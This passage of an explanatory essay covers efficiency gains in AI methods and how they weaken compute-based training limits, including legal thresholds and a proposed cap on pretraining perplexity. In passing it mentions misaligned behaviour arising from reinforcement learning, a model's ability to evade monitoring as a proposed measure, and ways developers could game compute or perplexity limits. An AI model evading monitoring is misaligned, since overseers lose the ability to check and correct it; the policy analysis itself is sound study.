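QLoRA did save memory, and researchers kept building on it. For example, *CLoQ* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improved the starting values of adapters on models compressed to as little as 2 bits per parameter. The saving does not extend to everyday use, because the software has to convert the model back to higher precision, as *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) points out. Dettmers and colleagues also reported that their best chatbot reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on one benchmark. But they warned that such benchmarks were not trustworthy, and GPT-4 remained far ahead in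 their own tournament.

Later tests did not support the speedup claimed for Sophia. In July 2023, *No Train No Gain* reported numerical failures when its researchers first added Sophia to their own training code. Wen, Hall and colleagues tested it more fully in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) and found no significant speedup on models below 0.5 billion parameters. Three of the four researchers had also worked on Sophia. The software in the original experiments had not fully shuffled the training data, so the best step size for the rival optimizer came out too small, which made Sophia look better. Wen and colleagues tested ten alternatives to AdamW, the usual form of Adam. The best gave a speedup of 1.4 times on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. A variant of a newer optimizer, Muon, has nevertheless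 been used to train the Chinese model Kimi K2.

Sophia was the only one of the four methods meant to reduce the compute needed for pretraining. QLoRA reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning, and the household experiment used a little fine-tuning to improve a small model at chosen tasks. Tree of Thoughts did not change training but used more compute for inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers. Yao and colleagues estimated that it generated 5 to 100 times as many tokens as chain of thought.

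### From prompted search to reasoning models

Yao and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that models be trained to deliberate, instead of having a program organise the deliberation from outside. OpenAI did something close to this with o1, released in September 2024. It trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The course notes *Reasoning with o1* (2025) describe a model that breaks problems into smaller steps, tries several strategies and corrects its errors, all within one long chain of thought. The model can thus write that a start was bad and begin again. Nobody has to define the steps or write a rating prompt for each new kind of problem.

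Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, compared the two approaches on eleven tasks. They ran Tree of Thoughts and other prompting methods on five conventional models, and gave o1 and its smaller version, o1-mini, plain prompts. With no outside search, o1-mini solved 77% of the Game of 24 problems, slightly above the 74% that made Tree of Thoughts famous. Tree search did worse than ordinary chain of thought in arithmetic, because the models chose wrong steps when they rated their own work, and its performance fell as tasks got harder. On one logic test, however, o1 did worse than GPT-4o, a conventional model.

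Some researchers who tried to reproduce o1 also used tree search in training, to generate long worked solutions for a model to imitate. *TSLM* (2026) trained a model on entire search trees, including the dead ends. That model solved every Game of 24 puzzle in the test, while the comparison method solved 17%. In a navigation task on grids larger than any it had trained on, it succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 42.7% for Tree of Thoughts.

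Work on prompted search continued. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reached 81% on the Game of 24 with fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts, and *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists later methods that score between 93.7% and 100%. But more search does not reliably improve answers. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy can fall as the token budget grows. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila and Maurya (2026) studied a method that merges similar branches to save work, and found that it ran out of paths to explore before it had used its budget. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), the main obstacles are the amount of computing required and the lack of reliable ratings, which researchers can so far automate only in narrow fields such as mathematics. Poor ratings had already spoiled some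 of the crosswords in 2023.

Shunyu Yao, first author of *Tree of Thoughts*, later joined OpenAI and wrote in the essay *The Second Half* that a new method for a particular task might improve results by 5%, while the next reasoning model would improve them by 30% without being designed for that task.

### How large the overhang was

The experiments took little time and money, which supports Mowshowitz's claim of an overhang. Yao and colleagues ran theirs in under two weeks for at most about $200 in fees, and the household training took an afternoon. A December 2023 survey of similar methods reached the conclusion stated in its title, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Most importantly, letting a model think for longer turned out to be far more useful than the first results suggested.

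His word "easy" is less justified. Getting from a search that worked on selected puzzles to a model that reasoned well across many subjects took 16 months and a leading company's training programme. The other results give weaker support. Sophia's gain came largely from a poor comparison, and the household skills did not carry over well to less familiar questions. A weekly newsletter also covers mostly successes, since researchers seldom write papers about obvious ideas that failed.

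Mowshowitz was right to hesitate over the world-model paper because few people had reacted to it. If a few hours of training on a gaming card could make a small model better than ChatGPT in general, other groups could have confirmed it within days and had good reason to try. Still, a week's silence is weak evidence, since experts may not have read the paper yet.

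## How efficiency gains weaken a limit on training compute

Suppose that governments had agreed in May 2023 to forbid any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, because they believed that a dangerous model needed about that much. Better methods would gradually bring the same model within reach of smaller runs. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, a limit that starts at T₀ has to fall to

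T(t) = T₀ × 2^(−t/h)

after t months to keep blocking that capability. December 2026 is about 42.5 months after the OpenAI post, and by then the choice of h matters a great deal. The last column below assumes chips that each sustain 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Halving time h | Limit needed in December 2026 | Chips that reach it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 39,000 |
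| 16 months | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 6,100 |
| 8 months | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | about 970 |
| 6 months | 7.4 × 10²² FLOP | about 280 |

With a halving time of eight months, the limit would now lie below the training compute of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Inspectors would have to watch everyone who owns a thousand chips, a much larger group than those who own 39,000. Another way to describe the change is to keep the limit fixed and say that effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since 2023, has grown. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then be equivalent to a run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 2023 efficiency.

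### Thresholds proposed in 2023

In *AI #13*, Mowshowitz feared that h might be short and that nobody could lengthen it while researchers published their methods. Yudkowsky had already proposed a remedy in *Time* that March. He wanted to cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, with no exception for governments or armies, and to lower the cap over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. Altman's Senate testimony contained a milder version of the same idea. Neither Yudkowsky nor Altman said how fast the limit should fall.

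David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as Davidad, proposed a limit of 10²⁴ operations, about three times the training compute of GPT-3. It covered the whole causal history of any number that a computer produces, so the total for a model's parameters would include every earlier calculation that influenced them. If the rule counted only the latest training run, a developer could evade it by stopping just short of the limit and starting a second run from the resulting parameters, or by having a large model write the training text for a small one. Counting the whole history prevents both. Taken literally, though, the rule is very hard to apply, because the total for a model trained on web pages would include the operations of every chatbot that helped write them.

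In June 2023, John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued on the forum LessWrong that algorithmic improvement was probably already faster than scaling. If he was right, a limit on compute would restrain only the slower of the two sources of progress.

### How fast methods improve

The best-known measurement at that time was OpenAI's "AI and Efficiency" (2020), which tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, the network that had transformed image recognition in 2012. By 2019 a newer design needed 44 times less, a halving every 15 or 16 months. Translation improved faster: the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, surpassed a system from three years earlier at translating English into French with 61 times less training compute. But OpenAI had few data points and declined to extrapolate from them. It also noted that efficiency figures leave out the breakthroughs that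 first make a capability possible.

Later estimates put progress in language models at about twice that rate. Steven Byrnes compared three of them in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The research group Epoch AI had found a halving time of 8 months. Amodei had guessed a fourfold gain per year, or a halving every 6 months. Hans Gundlach and colleagues had estimated a threefold gain per year, or a halving about every 7½ months, in *Price of Progress* (2025). Byrnes argued that the agreement is a coincidence because the figures describe different things.

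The threefold gain is in the cost of inference at a given quality. Byrnes thinks it comes mostly from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Distilled models improve as the largest models improve, but someone still has to train the large ones.

Epoch AI's figure does concern training. In a second 2025 paper, *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain to two changes whose benefit grows with scale. One was replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the Transformer. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. Byrnes gives an example of how this can mislead. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, a company that built larger Transformers over those years without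 changing its method would seem to have made a tenfold gain in method.

Byrnes suspects Amodei of counting some gains twice. A company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity might buy more chips, fall to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate, and then climb back to 60%. That recovery is a real engineering achievement, but multiplying it by the growth in the company's computing power counts it twice.

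Byrnes estimates that core learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer itself, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that rate, the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have had to fall only to about 4 × 10²⁴. Byrnes wrote quickly and admits having no experience of training language models. The estimate also excludes better training data, which can let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations.

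Byrnes gives a more useful example in GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. A small open project called nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes roughly attributes 6-fold of that gain to cheaper hardware, 5-fold to learning algorithms, 2.5-fold to making better use of the chips and 8-fold to data. Only the gains from algorithms and data weaken a limit set in FLOP, because the other two don't reduce the number of operations. Together, algorithms and data cut the operations needed 40-fold in seven years, which is a halving about every 16 months. The breakdown is guesswork and GPT-2 was tiny by today's standards, but the example suggests that 8 months is too short a halving time for this kind of limit.

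### What a compute limit can still do

Better methods also help the largest developers. If 1,000 chips can now do what once took 39,000, a company that still has 39,000 can train a much stronger model. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown made this argument in a 2023 paper on the spread of AI capabilities. The largest developers would usually reach a dangerous capability first, giving governments some time to prepare before others caught up. But preparation may not be enough, because if a certain level of skill suffices to design a biological weapon, models at that level remain dangerous even after the largest companies have built stronger ones.

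A second reply is that the best improvements may be hard to find without a lot of compute. The Chinchilla correction probably came as late as 2022 partly because researchers could detect the mistake only with many very large training runs. And if new methods help mainly at large scale, small developers gain less from them than the formula implies. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggested that once AI does most AI research, algorithmic progress might become much slower when training compute cannot grow, if much of that progress depends on methods that emerge only at new scales. As evidence against this, Davidson noted that additional research labour, much of it from AI, had already roughly doubled the speed of progress without compute becoming a bottleneck. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw no bottleneck ahead either.

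A limit on training compute is least effective against gains made after pretraining. Post-training may add a lot of ability to a finished base model with relatively few operations, so even a rule that counts those operations will underestimate their effect. Compute used at inference adds nothing to the model's training total, even if a user runs the model ten times as long to answer a question.

These gains have been large. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speedup around the time reasoning models appeared, when developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute for inference. These changes happened within a few months, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. A fourth index that Epoch AI examined, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions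 that recent training has not focused on.

Controls on chips can still limit inference, because serving millions of users or running thousands of AI systems as researchers takes a data centre. This is a reason to track computing power as a whole, a wider task than licensing training runs.

### Compute thresholds in law

The thresholds that legislators adopted trigger duties but do not forbid anything. President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order, which removed the federal threshold.

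The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models have had to assess and reduce those risks since August 2025, a year before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Act's preamble counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data towards the total, a modest version of Dalrymple's causal history. The Commission can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

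California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must publish information about them and report serious incidents, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

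In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because unmonitored clusters might soon be big enough to matter. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. Even so, some models that advanced the frontier apparently fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. The European threshold is ten times lower and probably covers most of them.

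### Perplexity as a substitute for compute

A limit could apply to what a training run achieves instead of what it consumes. In November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed to compare developers' models by log-perplexity, the average error in predicting held-out text:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half scores ln 2, or about 0.69. A limit on the score still applies to a developer who finds a way to reach a given score with a tenth of the compute, so nobody needs to estimate h.

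Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the tools that now check a model's chain of thought. He expected further transformative capabilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's data, but did not know what they would be.

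Pachocki also published the scores of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A user called gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The scores alone aren't enough to tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger runs. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the scores plotted against training FLOP, which would help to separate the two.

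*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Scores are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to particular dangers, they miss progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. Comparison is hard partly because companies split text into tokens differently. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Claude models would look closer to a shared limit than they are. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the error over the same stretch of text rather than per token.

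It is harder to stop a company from making its own score worse on purpose. Larsen and Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, use the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so one such token in the test text makes its log-perplexity infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still thought a limit on perplexity would be good, though less good than other ways to slow development.

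The omission of post-training is more serious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores. He concluded that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A cap set at GPT-4's level would thus have allowed most of that progress. He used scores for code alone, and he noted that they may not account for a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But the reasoning models were so much more capable than GPT-4 that a modest correction to the scores would hardly change the conclusion.

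Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. According to his figures, reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, o1's successor, yet scored 137 to o3's 149, so a cap would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also fears that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Companies could also spend the delay finding better ways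 to train, as Lorica (2026) relates in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

How much progress would a cap leave untouched? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted an equation of the form

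capability = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

with capability measured on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The coefficient c is the yearly gain among models with equally good pretraining, and it came to 6.9 points. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about 52% of that pace would have continued without any improvement in perplexity, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which answers a complaint by the philosopher Toby Ord that OpenAI's choice of code had distorted its graph.

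If the same holds for the leading companies' closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it holds for them, especially once a cap had made post-training and longer thinking the only ways to improve. Companies would then move staff and chips from pretraining to those methods, and progress under the cap might well be faster than estimated.
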